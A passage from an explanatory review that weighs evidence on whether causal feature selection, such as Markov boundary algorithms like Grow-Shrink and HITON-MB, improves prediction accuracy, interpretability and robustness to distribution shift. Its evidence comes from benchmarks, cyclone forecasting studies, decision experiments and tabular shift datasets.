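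GES completed only 9% of the tasks with 80 features within the computing budget and none with 100. The table shows results for the other two.

| Features | Algorithm | Share of the boundary found | Share of selected features that belong | Beats all features: ridge | Beats all features: XGBoost | Beats all features: TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69% | 84% | 49% | 49% | 21% |
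| 40 | HITON-MB | 43% | 76% | 11% | 25% | 5% |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 61% | 71% | 35% | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 18% | 58% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75% | 57% | 99% | 78% | 37% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 49% | 82% | 58% | 56% | 1% |

TabPFN did worse with the estimated set in most tasks at every size, although the true boundary would usually have helped it. Wan and colleagues' conclusion that estimated sets rarely beat the full set is right for TabPFN but too strong for the other models at 200 features, where Grow-Shrink improved ridge regression almost every time. These percentages measure how often a set won, not by how much.

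Wan and colleagues report no results for estimated boundaries on tasks with more than 200 features, where the true boundary helps most. They attribute this to the computation required, because the number of independence tests can grow very quickly with the number of features. But Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB took only about eight seconds per task at 200 features, and the published times don't show how fast running time grows beyond that.

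### Why a missing feature costs more than a surplus one

At 200 features, 82% of the features HITON-MB selects belong to the Markov boundary, compared with 57% for Grow-Shrink. Yet models trained on Grow-Shrink's selections are more accurate than models trained on all the features far more often than those trained on HITON-MB's. Grow-Shrink selects more useless features but misses fewer of the necessary ones.

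The earlier regression had 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1. If the boundary has 20 independent features, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 0.3, leaving one out adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the mean squared error, because its contribution to the outcome becomes unpredictable. We would have to add about 80 useless features to increase the error as much.

More data widens the difference. With 100,000 cases, the missing feature still costs 0.09, but the 80 useless ones cost only about 0.0008.

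If the remaining features partly predict the missing one, we lose only the part they can't predict. If they account for 75% of its variance, for example, the added error falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. Leaving out a very weak feature can even improve predictions. If its coefficient is 0.02, omitting it adds 0.0004 to the error, which is less than the 0.001 that estimating it would add. So when data is limited, the best feature set may be smaller or larger than the boundary.

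Wan and colleagues checked this by removing features from the true boundary or adding others to it. A missing feature reduced accuracy more than a surplus one for every model and table size they report. The ratio between the two losses was especially large for Lasso, which is barely affected by surplus features. For ridge regression, the ratio shrank as the tables got wider. They estimate that TabPFN does better with selected features than with all features only when the selection includes at least roughly 80% of the boundary. Neither algorithm reached 80% on average at any table size, which helps explain TabPFN's poor results.

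Researchers usually judge boundary algorithms by the F1 score, which weights missing and surplus features equally. At 200 features, HITON-MB scores 0.59 and Grow-Shrink 0.63, so the two look similar even though they affect prediction very differently. Wan and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training future algorithms with a heavier penalty for missing features and using prediction error to help select features.

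The children's other parents, such as allergy in the lung cancer example, are easy to miss because they may have no association with the outcome on their own. In SCM3K, the full boundary outperformed the parents and children alone by 11 to 21 percentage points for TabPFN in tables of 200 to 800 features, and by 10 to 17 points for ridge regression.

### Results on real datasets

SCM3K contains only artificial data with numerical outcomes. Gains in accuracy were smaller in an older, broader test on real data. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues used 13 datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and text classification, all with a yes/no outcome and many features. They compared HITON-PC, the part of HITON-MB that searches for the outcome's parents and children, with 43 alternatives, including no selection. They trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on each selected set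 of features and measured how well it separated the two classes on new cases.

| Compared with the 43 alternatives, HITON-PC was | Accuracy | Size of the selected set |
|---|---|---|
| significantly better (for size: smaller) | 9 | 21 |
| not significantly different | 33 | 16 |
| significantly worse (for size: larger) | 1 | 6 |

Only one alternative was more accurate, and it scored features individually. It was better by an average of only 0.018, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it kept many more features. The six alternatives that chose smaller sets were other causal algorithms, and they were 0.06 to 0.10 less accurate.

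So the main benefit was a smaller set of features with about the same accuracy, which is useful when each feature is a laboratory test that costs money. Aliferis and colleagues remark that a support vector machine using all the features is in practice about as accurate as one using the best selection of them.

Their results differ from SCM3K's in two other ways. HITON-PC leaves out the children's other parents, yet it performed well, possibly because such features matter less in real data than in random graphs. Computing time was also less of a problem. On a dataset with more than 100,000 features, the search took 10 to 52 minutes, depending on the settings. It saved time by conditioning on at most four features at once and not looking for the whole boundary.

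How well a selected set of features works also depends on the classifier. Yu and colleagues compared boundary algorithms on gisette, a dataset for telling apart handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, was right at most 60% of the time with the three features chosen by Grow-Shrink. Its accuracy reached 91% with the four features chosen by IAMB, and 97% with HITON-MB's features, which numbered between about 360 and 510 depending on the setting. But a support vector machine was right only 75% of the time with HITON-MB's features, compared with 91% with IAMB's four. Five other algorithms produced no result on this dataset.

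Training only on causes gives less accurate predictions. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared feature sets on 16 real classification tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They used published research to decide which features were causes. Of the 25 features in their diabetes task, they considered only four to be clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Six others, including high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably effects of diabetes.

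On test data from the same setting as the training data, models trained on all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models trained on only the clear causes did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Adding possible causes improved the results, but these models still did not beat the ones trained on all the features.

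This is what the theory predicts for a set that leaves out effects of the outcome. The cautious labelling may also have excluded some real causes. These results are therefore evidence against using only known causes when accuracy is the goal, but they don't test the Markov boundary. Also, 13 of the 16 tasks have fewer than 200 features, and in SCM3K even the true boundary improved accuracy only slightly in tables of that size.

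### Causal selection against SHAP ranking

In the farming example, keeping only the two features with the highest Shapley values dropped one of the causes. Ma and Tourani give a version with three causes, where the loss is larger. The redundant feature gets a Shapley value of 25.5% and each cause gets 16.5%, so the top three features are the redundant one and two of the causes. These explain 62.5% of the variance, while the three causes explain 75%. All four features together also explain 75%, so the loss comes entirely from cutting the list at three.

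There is little direct evidence on how often this matters in real data. *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* (2025) tests 14 selection methods on four datasets. One is the usual SHAP ranking, and another, called PPFS, estimates the Markov boundary. PPFS shuffles a feature's values among the cases and keeps the feature only if the real values predict clearly better than the shuffled ones. Results for PPFS are available for two of the datasets:

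- **Arcene** contains protein measurements from 900 cancer patients and healthy people. It has 10,000 features, of which 3,000 are artificial distractors. PPFS chose 12 features. The SHAP ranking needed at least 100 to do better.
- **Ionosphere** contains 351 radar signals with 34 features. PPFS chose 10 and did slightly worse than a model with all 34. The SHAP ranking did slightly better than PPFS once it kept more than about 10.

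The SHAP ranking could reach higher accuracy than PPFS on both datasets, and it was about 100 times faster. But on Arcene it needed at least eight times as many features, so PPFS may be the better choice when measurements are expensive. Two datasets and one boundary algorithm are too few to show which approach is generally more accurate.

The paper takes the higher accuracy of the SHAP ranking on Arcene as a sign that PPFS did not find the true boundary. That is plausible, but high accuracy wouldn't have shown that it did, because very different sets of features can predict about equally well. For example, when each method selected 100 features on Arcene, any two selections had in common at most 9.9% of the features that appeared in either.

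A small medical study also found that the better method depended on the number of features allowed. In *Machine learning driven biomarker selection for medical diagnosis*, Bavikadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used 3,440 antibody measurements from 50 people with stomach cancer and 50 without. They selected measurements using either a "causal" score or a standard test of each measurement's association with cancer. They set each model to classify 90% of the healthy people correctly and counted how many patients it detected. With three measurements, the best model using the causal score detected 12 of the 50 patients, and the best using the standard test detected 10. With ten measurements, the best model using the causal score detected 16, and the best using the standard test detected 26.

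A difference of two patients could easily be chance. The score measures how much a marker adds, on average, to the diagnostic value of related markers. It doesn't use a causal graph, so the study provides little evidence about the Markov boundary. The study also doesn't test a SHAP ranking.

*Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* recommends always training a model on all the features first and using its accuracy as a baseline for choosing between selection methods, because the full set came close to the best result on all four of its datasets. On one of them, a collection of texts to sort by genre, no selection method beat the full set.

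## In storm forecasting, did causal selection give more accurate and more interpretable models?

Storms are a good test for causal selection because weather archives hold thousands of measurements for each one, most of them nearly redundant, and meteorologists know enough physics to judge whether a selected feature makes sense. Two studies by overlapping teams compare causal selection with importance ranking on tropical cyclones (typhoons in the western Pacific, hurricanes in the Atlantic).

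### Pacific typhoons: 31 inputs instead of 3,978

For the Pacific study, Ganesh S. and colleagues collected data on 260 cyclones from 2001 to 2020. They described each cyclone by 234 quantities, such as humidity or rising air at a certain height, averaged over the storm's core or its surroundings. The models use each quantity at 17 times, from three days to one day before the time being forecast, for a total of 234 × 17 = 3,978 inputs. They predict the storm's highest wind speed, central air pressure and total rainfall.

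The selection algorithm, PC₁, drops any input that adds nothing to the strongest of the others. A stricter significance threshold leaves fewer inputs. Ganesh S. and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on 150 training storms, kept the one whose model did best on 55 validation storms, and tested that model on 55 other storms.

The table shows each linear regression model's R² on the test storms, with the number of inputs in brackets. An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

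| Selection method | Wind speed | Central pressure | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (PC₁) | 0.80 (31) | 0.89 (17) | 0.62 (90) |
| Random-forest importance | 0.79 (420) | 0.91 (240) | 0.63 (140) |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.59 (40) | 0.92 (440) | 0.64 (120) |
| Random choice | 0.75 (130) | 0.86 (420) | 0.54 (290) |
| None | −0.01 (3,978) | 0.51 (3,978) | −0.39 (3,978) |

With all 3,978 inputs, the regression explained 98% of the variance in wind speed among the training storms but none among the test storms. Almost any method of selecting fewer inputs fixed this overfitting. With 130 inputs picked at random, the regression explained 75% of the variance among the test storms, only five percentage points less than with causally selected inputs.

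Causal selection scored highest for wind, but only by 0.01. For pressure and rainfall, both importance ranking and correlation ranking scored slightly higher. The scores have no margins of error, and 55 test storms are too few to draw firm conclusions from differences of 0.01 to 0.03. The methods differed much more clearly in the number of inputs. For wind, the causal model needed 31 inputs, while the importance ranking needed 420. Causal selection was also more accurate for wind when the models had fewer than 50 inputs.

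Correlation ranking probably did badly for wind because its 40 inputs largely repeated each other. Suppose measurements of rising air at two neighbouring heights each have a correlation of 0.6 with wind speed, and of 0.95 with each other. Humidity has a correlation of 0.4 with wind speed and is unrelated to the rising air. The two top-ranked inputs together explain 37% of the variance in wind speed, while one of them plus humidity explains 52%. PC₁ drops the second height because it adds almost no information to the first. Correlation ranking includes humidity only if it keeps enough inputs, which may be why it did well for pressure with 440.

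Random forests gained less from selection, as expected of models that can ignore useless inputs. For wind, a forest scored 0.79 with every input, 0.78 with 17 causally selected inputs, and 0.81 with the 560 most correlated inputs, which was the study's highest score for wind. For rainfall, causal selection raised the forest's score from 0.58 to 0.62.

Ganesh S. and colleagues call the importance ranking "eXplainable Artificial Intelligence", which readers could take to mean SHAP. In their supplement, they say they used Gini importance, which adds up how much a forest's splits on a feature reduce the error on the training data. They left SHAP rankings for future work. A SHAP ranking might need a similarly long list of features, since it also spreads credit over redundant inputs, but the study didn't test this.

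They also tried PCMCI, an algorithm that adds a second round of tests to PC₁. These tests reject false links that arise because each quantity resembles its own recent past, so PCMCI is better suited to finding causes. The two algorithms did about equally well for forecasts six hours ahead, but PCMCI's selections predicted much worse than PC₁'s a day ahead. The selection that predicts more accurately may therefore not contain more real causes.

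### Atlantic hurricanes and an operational forecast

Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, applied the approach to the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS), a linear regression that has been in operation since 1991. The National Hurricane Center averages eight models in one of its intensity forecasts, including a version of SHIPS and Google DeepMind's AI model, according to its *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (updated June 2026). Neither cyclone study compares its forecasts with DeepMind's, so their results are about improving simple statistical models.

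The Atlantic study used data from 247 storms to predict the change in wind speed over the next one to five days. Its 214 candidate predictors all describe conditions at the time of the forecast. The change is harder to predict than the wind speed itself, because a storm that is strong today will usually still be fairly strong tomorrow.

Ganesh S. and colleagues set aside 31 storms for testing and divided the other 216 into training and validation storms in seven ways. For each division, they compared linear regressions that used four sets of inputs: the causally selected ones, the most correlated ones, those with the highest Gini importance in a random forest, and all the available inputs. The causal set had the highest median R² on the test storms for forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, but it had no advantage for longer forecasts.

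The study tested all seven models for each method on the same 31 storms. The spread in their results therefore shows how much the choice of training storms matters, but not how much the ranking of the methods would change with different test storms.

The researchers then looked for new predictors to add to SHIPS, requiring each to appear in the best causal model for at least four of the seven divisions. Six predictors qualified. Three of them measure wind shear, the difference in wind between two heights, which tends to disrupt a storm. Potential vorticity measures how fast air is spinning, adjusted for how stable its layers are.

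| Proposed predictor | Distance from the storm's centre | Selected for forecasts of | Passed SHIPS screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, surface to about 1.5 km | 200–800 km | 24, 48 and 96 hours | no |
| Wind shear, surface to about 1.5 km | 200–1,000 km | 48, 72 and 120 hours | no |
| Wind shear, about 1.5 to 9 km | 200–800 km | 24 and 48 hours | yes |
| Humidity near the surface | 200–800 km | 24 and 48 hours | no |
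| Humidity near the surface | 0–500 km | 48 and 72 hours | yes |
| Potential vorticity at about 5.5 km | 200–800 km | 72 hours | yes |

Adding all six to the 21 original SHIPS predictors improved linear forecasts up to 72 hours ahead but made them worse at longer range. At 120 hours, the linear model with the added predictors did worse than predicting the average change. A neural network with the same predictors improved at every range.

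The last column of the table comes from a more realistic test, the screening that SHIPS applies to any new predictor. Each of the six had to raise the explained variance by at least 0.2%, averaged over five consecutive forecast times, and be significant at the 99% level for at least five forecast times. Three passed, and remained significant when the regression included all of them.

Ganesh S. and colleagues trained SHIPS on storms from 1982 to 2021, once with its current 28 predictors and once with the three additions. They then made forecasts for the storms of 2022 to 2024, using only information that would have been available at the time. The additions reduced the average error at every range, with the largest gains at 120 to 168 hours. Those gains were significant at the 90% level, a lenient standard that about one comparison in ten would reach by chance.

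The gains came at long range in the operational version but at short range in the earlier experiments. Ganesh S. and colleagues think this is because the operational version also uses forecasts of the storm's future surroundings, while the experiments used only current conditions. At short range, the storm's current strength and recent trend already determine most of the operational forecast.

This is good evidence that the three predictors are useful, because none of the test storms were used to choose them. It is weaker evidence for causal selection, because nobody put the best candidates from a correlation or importance ranking through the same screening, and those might have improved SHIPS as much. The National Hurricane Center's *Release Notes* (2026) for its forecasting software list new SHIPS coefficients for the 2026 season but no new predictors.

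### What SHAP showed about the hurricane models

Ganesh S. and colleagues used SHAP to investigate why the neural network made better use of the six added predictors than the linear regression did. They computed Kernel SHAP values for the 24-hour forecasts in 240 test cases. In both models, the most important predictor was how far the storm's current strength fell short of the maximum its environment could support. Among the six additions, the linear model relied mostly on wind shear and the network mostly on humidity.

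Causal selection doesn't determine which features will be most important in a model. The two models had the same inputs but different SHAP rankings, so reading the rankings as causal would lead to two different conclusions about what strengthens hurricanes. The linear model's ranking also predicted the results of the operational test poorly. Two of the three shear measures failed and one humidity measure passed, although SHIPS is linear too.

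The network also lowered its forecast when humidity within 500 km of the centre was higher, but raised it when humidity between 200 and 800 km was higher. Ganesh S. and colleagues found this surprising, because moist air near the centre usually goes with strengthening. They suggest that the network responds to the difference between inner and outer humidity.

That is plausible, but it means that neither sign alone describes the effect of humidity. The outer region contains 84% of the inner region's area. Suppose a model adds 3 units to its forecast for each unit of outer humidity and subtracts 2 for each unit of inner humidity. If the air becomes one unit moister everywhere, the forecast rises by 1, although a SHAP plot would show higher inner humidity lowering the forecast. The inner measure acts partly as a correction to the outer one, much as breakfast corrects the glucose reading in the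 diabetes example. To see how such a model treats moist air in general, one could raise both measures together and see how the forecast changes.

Ganesh S. and colleagues also examined Hurricane Larry, an Atlantic storm from 2021. They compared two neural networks, one with the original SHIPS predictors and one with the six additions. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction, the difference between the two forecasts splits exactly into three parts:

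forecast with additions − forecast without = change in the average forecast + change in the SHAP values of the shared predictors + SHAP values of the additions

The original network mostly overestimated how much Larry would strengthen. The additions reduced this error, especially after the first 54 hours, and most of the change came from inner humidity and potential vorticity. This is a sound use of SHAP, because the question is why two models' forecasts differ. But Ganesh S. and colleagues also describe a "suppressing influence" of inner humidity on the storm, which the calculation can't establish. They chose Larry because the additions improved its forecasts more than those of any other test storm, so this example shows the method at its best.

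### Were the selected models easier to interpret?

Both studies present interpretability as a benefit of causal selection. Interpretability can mean that a model has few inputs, that its inputs make physical sense, that the selection stays the same when the data change, or that people understand and use the model better. A model can have any of these qualities without the others.

In the Pacific study, causal selection clearly made the model smaller. A meteorologist can read through 31 inputs in a few minutes, but not 420. The shorter list can still be hard to interpret, because it includes the same quantity at different times, such as a measure of the energy available for thunderstorms at both 24 and 36 hours before the forecast time. If these values are strongly correlated, their separate coefficients mean little. In the Atlantic, causal selection made the operational model slightly larger,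 from 28 predictors to 31.

The claim that the inputs make physical sense rests on the researchers' own judgment. In a cyclone, air flows inwards near the surface, rises, and flows outwards near the top. The Pacific models with causal selection favored the inflow and outflow, while those with correlation ranking favored the rising air. Ganesh S. and colleagues conclude that PC₁ removed a spurious link, because the rising air is a consequence of the inflow and outflow.

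Their argument about the rising air is inconsistent. They suggest that it could be a confounder, but also that it results from the other flows and helps the storm strengthen. If the last two claims are true, the rising air is a mediator and has a real effect on the storm. PC₁ may have removed it only because the earlier inflow and outflow contained the same information. A meteorologist could probably have explained keeping it just as convincingly.

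The Atlantic researchers cite earlier physical research to support their six predictors, such as work on how dry air and wind shear weaken storms. But they did so after seeing which predictors had been selected, and one of the six had an unexpected sign in the neural network. A stronger test would be to have meteorologists rate lists of predictors without knowing which method produced each one.

For stability, the Atlantic study requires a predictor to appear in at least four of the seven best models, which protects against predictors that depend on a few unusual storms. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because any two training sets share at least 152 of their roughly 184 storms. Ganesh S. and colleagues report how often predictors appear only for causal selection, so the study doesn't show that causal selection is more stable than importance ranking. *Robust causality and false attribution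 in data-driven earth science discoveries* proposes a similar check for causal links in climate data, repeating the search on many subsamples and filtering out unreliable links.

### Why the selected set is not a list of causes

Neither study can rule out hidden common causes, so even a stable and plausible predictor can be a proxy for something else. The Pacific researchers warn that features selected because of a hidden common cause might fail on storms unlike those in the training data. The Atlantic researchers write that the output "should not be interpreted as truth" and call it a plausible approximation.

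They also note that the dataset may leave out important predictors such as surface latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries from the sea into the air. Evaporation moistens the air near the surface and also fuels the storm. If the flux is missing, humidity could be selected partly because it reflects evaporation.

Better forecasts for unseen storms don't show that the selected features are causes. Ganesh S. and colleagues assume that real causes improve these forecasts and that spurious features make them worse, so they chose the significance threshold by testing forecasts on validation storms. They tried thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.6. At 0.6, a single test would keep 60% of the features that carry no information, so the final selection depends heavily on predictive accuracy. But if air pressure were missing from the data, a barometer reading would also improve forecasts for new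 storms, however the storms were divided between training and validation, even though barometers don't affect storms.

### Do causal explanations help people?

Forecasters didn't use the models in either cyclone study, so the last meaning of interpretability is untested there. Studies in other fields give mixed results. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), participants preferred explanations based on causal reasoning to those based on rules of thumb, whatever type of explanation they saw, but this preference doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone make a better decision.

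Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, measured decisions directly. They asked 1,718 people which of four options would best help a new college student avoid gaining weight. The right answer was a healthy diet. Some participants first saw a simple causal diagram of what affects body weight, some read the same information as text, and some got no extra information.

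| Information | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Causal text | 82.7% |
| Causal diagram | 80.1% |

The diagram was accurate, yet people who saw it made worse choices. In a second experiment, on managing diabetes, causal information improved the decisions of people with no experience of the disease and worsened those of people who had it or cared for someone with it. In later experiments, it lowered the confidence of experienced people and raised that of the others. Zheng and colleagues think the harm may come from feeling familiar with a subject rather than from knowing more about it.

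Too much information seems to be part of the problem. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) compared a large diagram of the influences on body weight with small diagrams that showed only the paths relevant to each decision. People decided best with the small diagrams. Highlighting the relevant path in the large diagram also helped. Adding even a little irrelevant information to a small diagram made decisions worse. When participants could choose how much to see, those who chose the most complex diagram did worse.

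This gives some support to the idea that fewer inputs make a model more useful, but the small diagrams worked because they matched the decision. The 31 inputs that PC₁ selects for predicting wind speed don't match any particular decision. The participants were also members of the public choosing what someone should do, whereas a hurricane forecaster can't change the storm and mainly needs to know when to distrust a model. Researchers could test whether causal explanations help with that by showing forecasters the same predictions with either a causal explanation or a SHAP plot, and counting how many of the bad forecasts they catch with each.

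## Do models built on causal features hold up better when the setting changes?

The cyclone studies tested their models on new storms, but always in the same ocean as the training storms. Many models have to work in a hospital, state or year that their training data didn't cover. Accuracy usually drops in these new settings, as Nastl and Hardt note, and many researchers hope that causal features will limit the loss.

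### Why causes should be the safest inputs

Take the asbestos example again with simpler numbers. Y is the amount of scarring in a worker's lungs, X is past exposure to asbestos, and C is a score for breathlessness:

Y = X + noise

C = Y + noise

X and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We train a model in one hospital and use it in another.

Suppose the second hospital may differ in any way except in how exposure produces scarring. Its patients may have had more exposure, and its staff may score breathlessness differently. A model that predicts Y = X still has a mean squared error of 1, because its only error is the noise in Y. A linear model that gives C any nonzero weight could have an arbitrarily large error, because the new breathlessness scores could be off by any amount. So could a model with a different coefficient for X, because the new patients'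 exposure could be far higher. The model that uses only the causal parent, with its true coefficient, therefore has the smallest worst-case error.

Nastl and Hardt give the general result that models built on causal features hold up in a new setting if the features include all the outcome's causal parents and the new setting differs from the old one only through interventions on the features. Under these conditions, the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. Invariant causal prediction uses this same stability to find the parents.

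### What the guarantee costs

If the two hospitals are alike, the best prediction from both features is (X + C)/2. Its error is 0.5, half that of X alone. If the second hospital's breathlessness scores are a points higher, each prediction is a/2 too high, and the error becomes

0.5 + a²/4

This exceeds 1 only when a is more than about 1.41. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.73 in the first hospital, so they have to shift by roughly 0.8 standard deviations before leaving them out lowers the error. The table shows the errors for other differences between the hospitals.

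| Difference in the second hospital | Error with X alone | Error with X and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patients had more exposure to asbestos | 1 | 0.5 |
| Breathlessness scores are 1 point higher | 1 | 0.75 |
| Breathlessness scores are 2 points higher | 1 | 1.5 |
| Staff enter the old average score for everyone | 1 | 1.25 |
| An unrecorded cause adds 2 units of scarring | 5 | 1.5 |

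In the second row, exposure, scarring and breathlessness all rise together, so both models work as well as before. The last row violates the theorem's conditions, because a cause of the outcome is missing from the data. The model with X alone can't account for the extra scarring, but the other model accounts for half of it, because the patients are also more breathless. Including an effect of the outcome can therefore make a model less robust or more robust, depending on what changes.

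### A test on 16 real datasets

Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) found 18 papers on how to develop clinical prediction models that work in new populations (*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*). Several of these papers recommend choosing features by their place in a causal graph. The reviewers note that such methods are rarely used in practice and suggest comparing them on simulated and real data.

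Nastl and Hardt also ran a large test of this kind when they compared feature sets on 16 tasks. Most of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Each dataset covers several settings, and the researchers trained models on some and tested them on another. In the diabetes task, for example, the settings are different racial groups.

They labelled the features by three rules:

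- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly influences the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that may also be effects of the outcome and those whose influence is plausible but uncertain.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome almost certainly influences the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

Obesity is only arguably a cause of diabetes under these rules, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. The sets vary greatly in size between tasks.

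| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| College Scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, they trained tree-based models such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to cope with distribution shift. They tuned each method with 50 trials and chose among the resulting models using only their accuracy in the original settings. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

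Models with all the features were the most accurate in the new setting in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, as they were in the original settings. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the clear causes came last. The size of the differences depended on the task. In the new setting, the best model beat a constant guess by about one percentage point for diabetes and by more than ten for income.

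Accuracy also dropped significantly less between settings with all the features than with the clear causes in seven tasks. The clear causes had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. A constant prediction can be very stable, so a small drop is only useful if the model was accurate in the first place.

Five of the tasks have anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the original settings, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks. The breathlessness score shows how this can happen, since it improves predictions as long as its relation to scarring doesn't change too much.

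### Methods that look for stable relations

Sorting features by hand might have been the weak point, so Nastl and Hardt also tried methods that learn from the data which relations are stable. The best known is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. It transforms the features so that the same prediction rule is best in every training setting.

Suppose we train on two hospitals, and the second scores breathlessness (C) 2 points higher. The best rule using both exposure (X) and C is (X + C)/2 in the first hospital and (X + C)/2 − 1 in the second. No rule that uses C is best in both, but Y = X is the best rule using exposure alone in each hospital, so IRM should discard C. If the hospitals differ only in their patients' exposure, (X + C)/2 is best in both and IRM can keep C. So what IRM can learn depends on how the training settings differ.

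A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalizes a model whose error varies between training settings. Both methods need at least two training settings with enough data, which eight of the tasks provide. IRM, REx and three similar methods never did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features, but they were usually more accurate than models trained on the clear causes. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found roughly the same causes as the researchers, or may have learned too little to predict well.

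Algorithms that search for an outcome's direct causes mostly returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction found direct causes in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, in one of 14. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, but weeks worked is more likely a result of unemployment than a cause. None of the feature sets these algorithms found did better than the arguably causal features.

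### Was the test fair to causal features?

The theorem requires all the outcome's causal parents, and a set of four clear causes of diabetes surely leaves some out. Nastl and Hardt included the arguably causal features for this reason. But in seven of the 16 tasks, those features make up at least 80% of the total, so using them could hardly have given very different results from using all the features. The wider set also leaves out any causes that nobody recorded.

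The researchers also checked whether mislabeled features could explain the outcome. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features. The exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly. Some models improved when they didn't use the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill almost certainly affects the answer. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this. The models may have learned how hard each skill was for the students in the training data, which may have differed for the other students.

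Another objection is that the settings may have been too similar. The guarantee covers the worst of all possible changes, while each task tests only one change that actually occurred. Nastl and Hardt agree that causal features predict best only after a strong shift, and their simulations support this. They also show that causal features have no advantage when a new setting contains the same kinds of people in different proportions and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome. The best model for the old setting is then also the best for the new one, so an analyst should use every feature.

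Causal effects can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research which found that smaller school classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. A model that used only class size would have learned a real effect in one state but still predicted poorly in the other.

They reply to these objections that the findings show how rarely the theory's assumptions hold in ordinary tables of data about people, and don't contradict the theory itself. They think advocates of causal methods should now provide real datasets where the methods work. They suggest two candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of computer system. The second resembles the hospital that scores breathlessness differently, because the records change while the illness stays the same.

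These conclusions are reasonable for an analyst with this kind of table. The study is much weaker evidence about what would happen with a complete set of parents and a severe shift, because few if any of the 16 tasks have both.

### Hidden confounders that change between settings

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models with all the features did so well. They suggest that settings often differ in the distribution of a hidden confounder. For example, US states have different economic policies, which may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. When the confounder's distribution changes, the relation between the recorded features and the outcome also changes, even if every causal mechanism stays the same.

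In the drug example, the dose is X = U + e and recovery is Y = X − 3U, where U is the hidden severity of the illness. Suppose the dataset also records the number of nurse visits, P = U + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.25. Sicker patients get more visits on average, but the visits don't affect recovery. Now suppose the model is used at a hospital where patients are on average 2 units more severely ill.

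| Model | Prediction | Error in the first hospital | Error in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose only, fitted to the data | −0.5X | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Dose only, with its true effect | X | 9 | 45 |
| Dose and nurse visits | 0.5X − 2P | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The dose is the only recorded cause, but the model that also uses nurse visits is far more accurate in both hospitals. The visits are a proxy for severity, so they reflect most of the change. Predictions based on the drug's true effect are the least accurate, because they don't account for the fact that patients on high doses tend to be sicker.

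Reddy and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which Y rises with X within every setting but falls with X when the settings are pooled. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM and two other methods designed for distribution shift. Adding summary figures for each setting, such as the average of X, to the regression's inputs corrected the direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

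Their main theorem concerns information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the prediction, φ(X) is what the model extracts from the features, and E is the setting. In words, the information a prediction gives about the outcome equals the information the extracted features give about it within each setting, minus the part the prediction doesn't use. The theorem applies when a hidden confounder influences both the features and the outcome, and the features are either all causes or all effects of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn the setting-specific relations that IRM tries to remove.

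The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose every patient in one hospital has a hidden condition and no patient in another does. The condition raises both X and Y, while X has almost no effect on Y. X barely helps predict Y within each hospital, but it helps a lot in the pooled data because a patient with a high X probably comes from the first hospital. The two sides of the equation therefore differ. The proof uses the causal graph to decide which of two dependencies is larger, but a graph only shows which dependencies can exist.

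The evidence that hidden confounding is common in real data is also weak. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the relation between features and outcome changes across settings in eight of the datasets that Nastl and Hardt used. For seven of them, the estimates are between 1.9 and 2.1, which can't be right because a yes/no outcome contains at most one bit of information. Even correct estimates would show only that the relation changes, which can happen without a hidden confounder.

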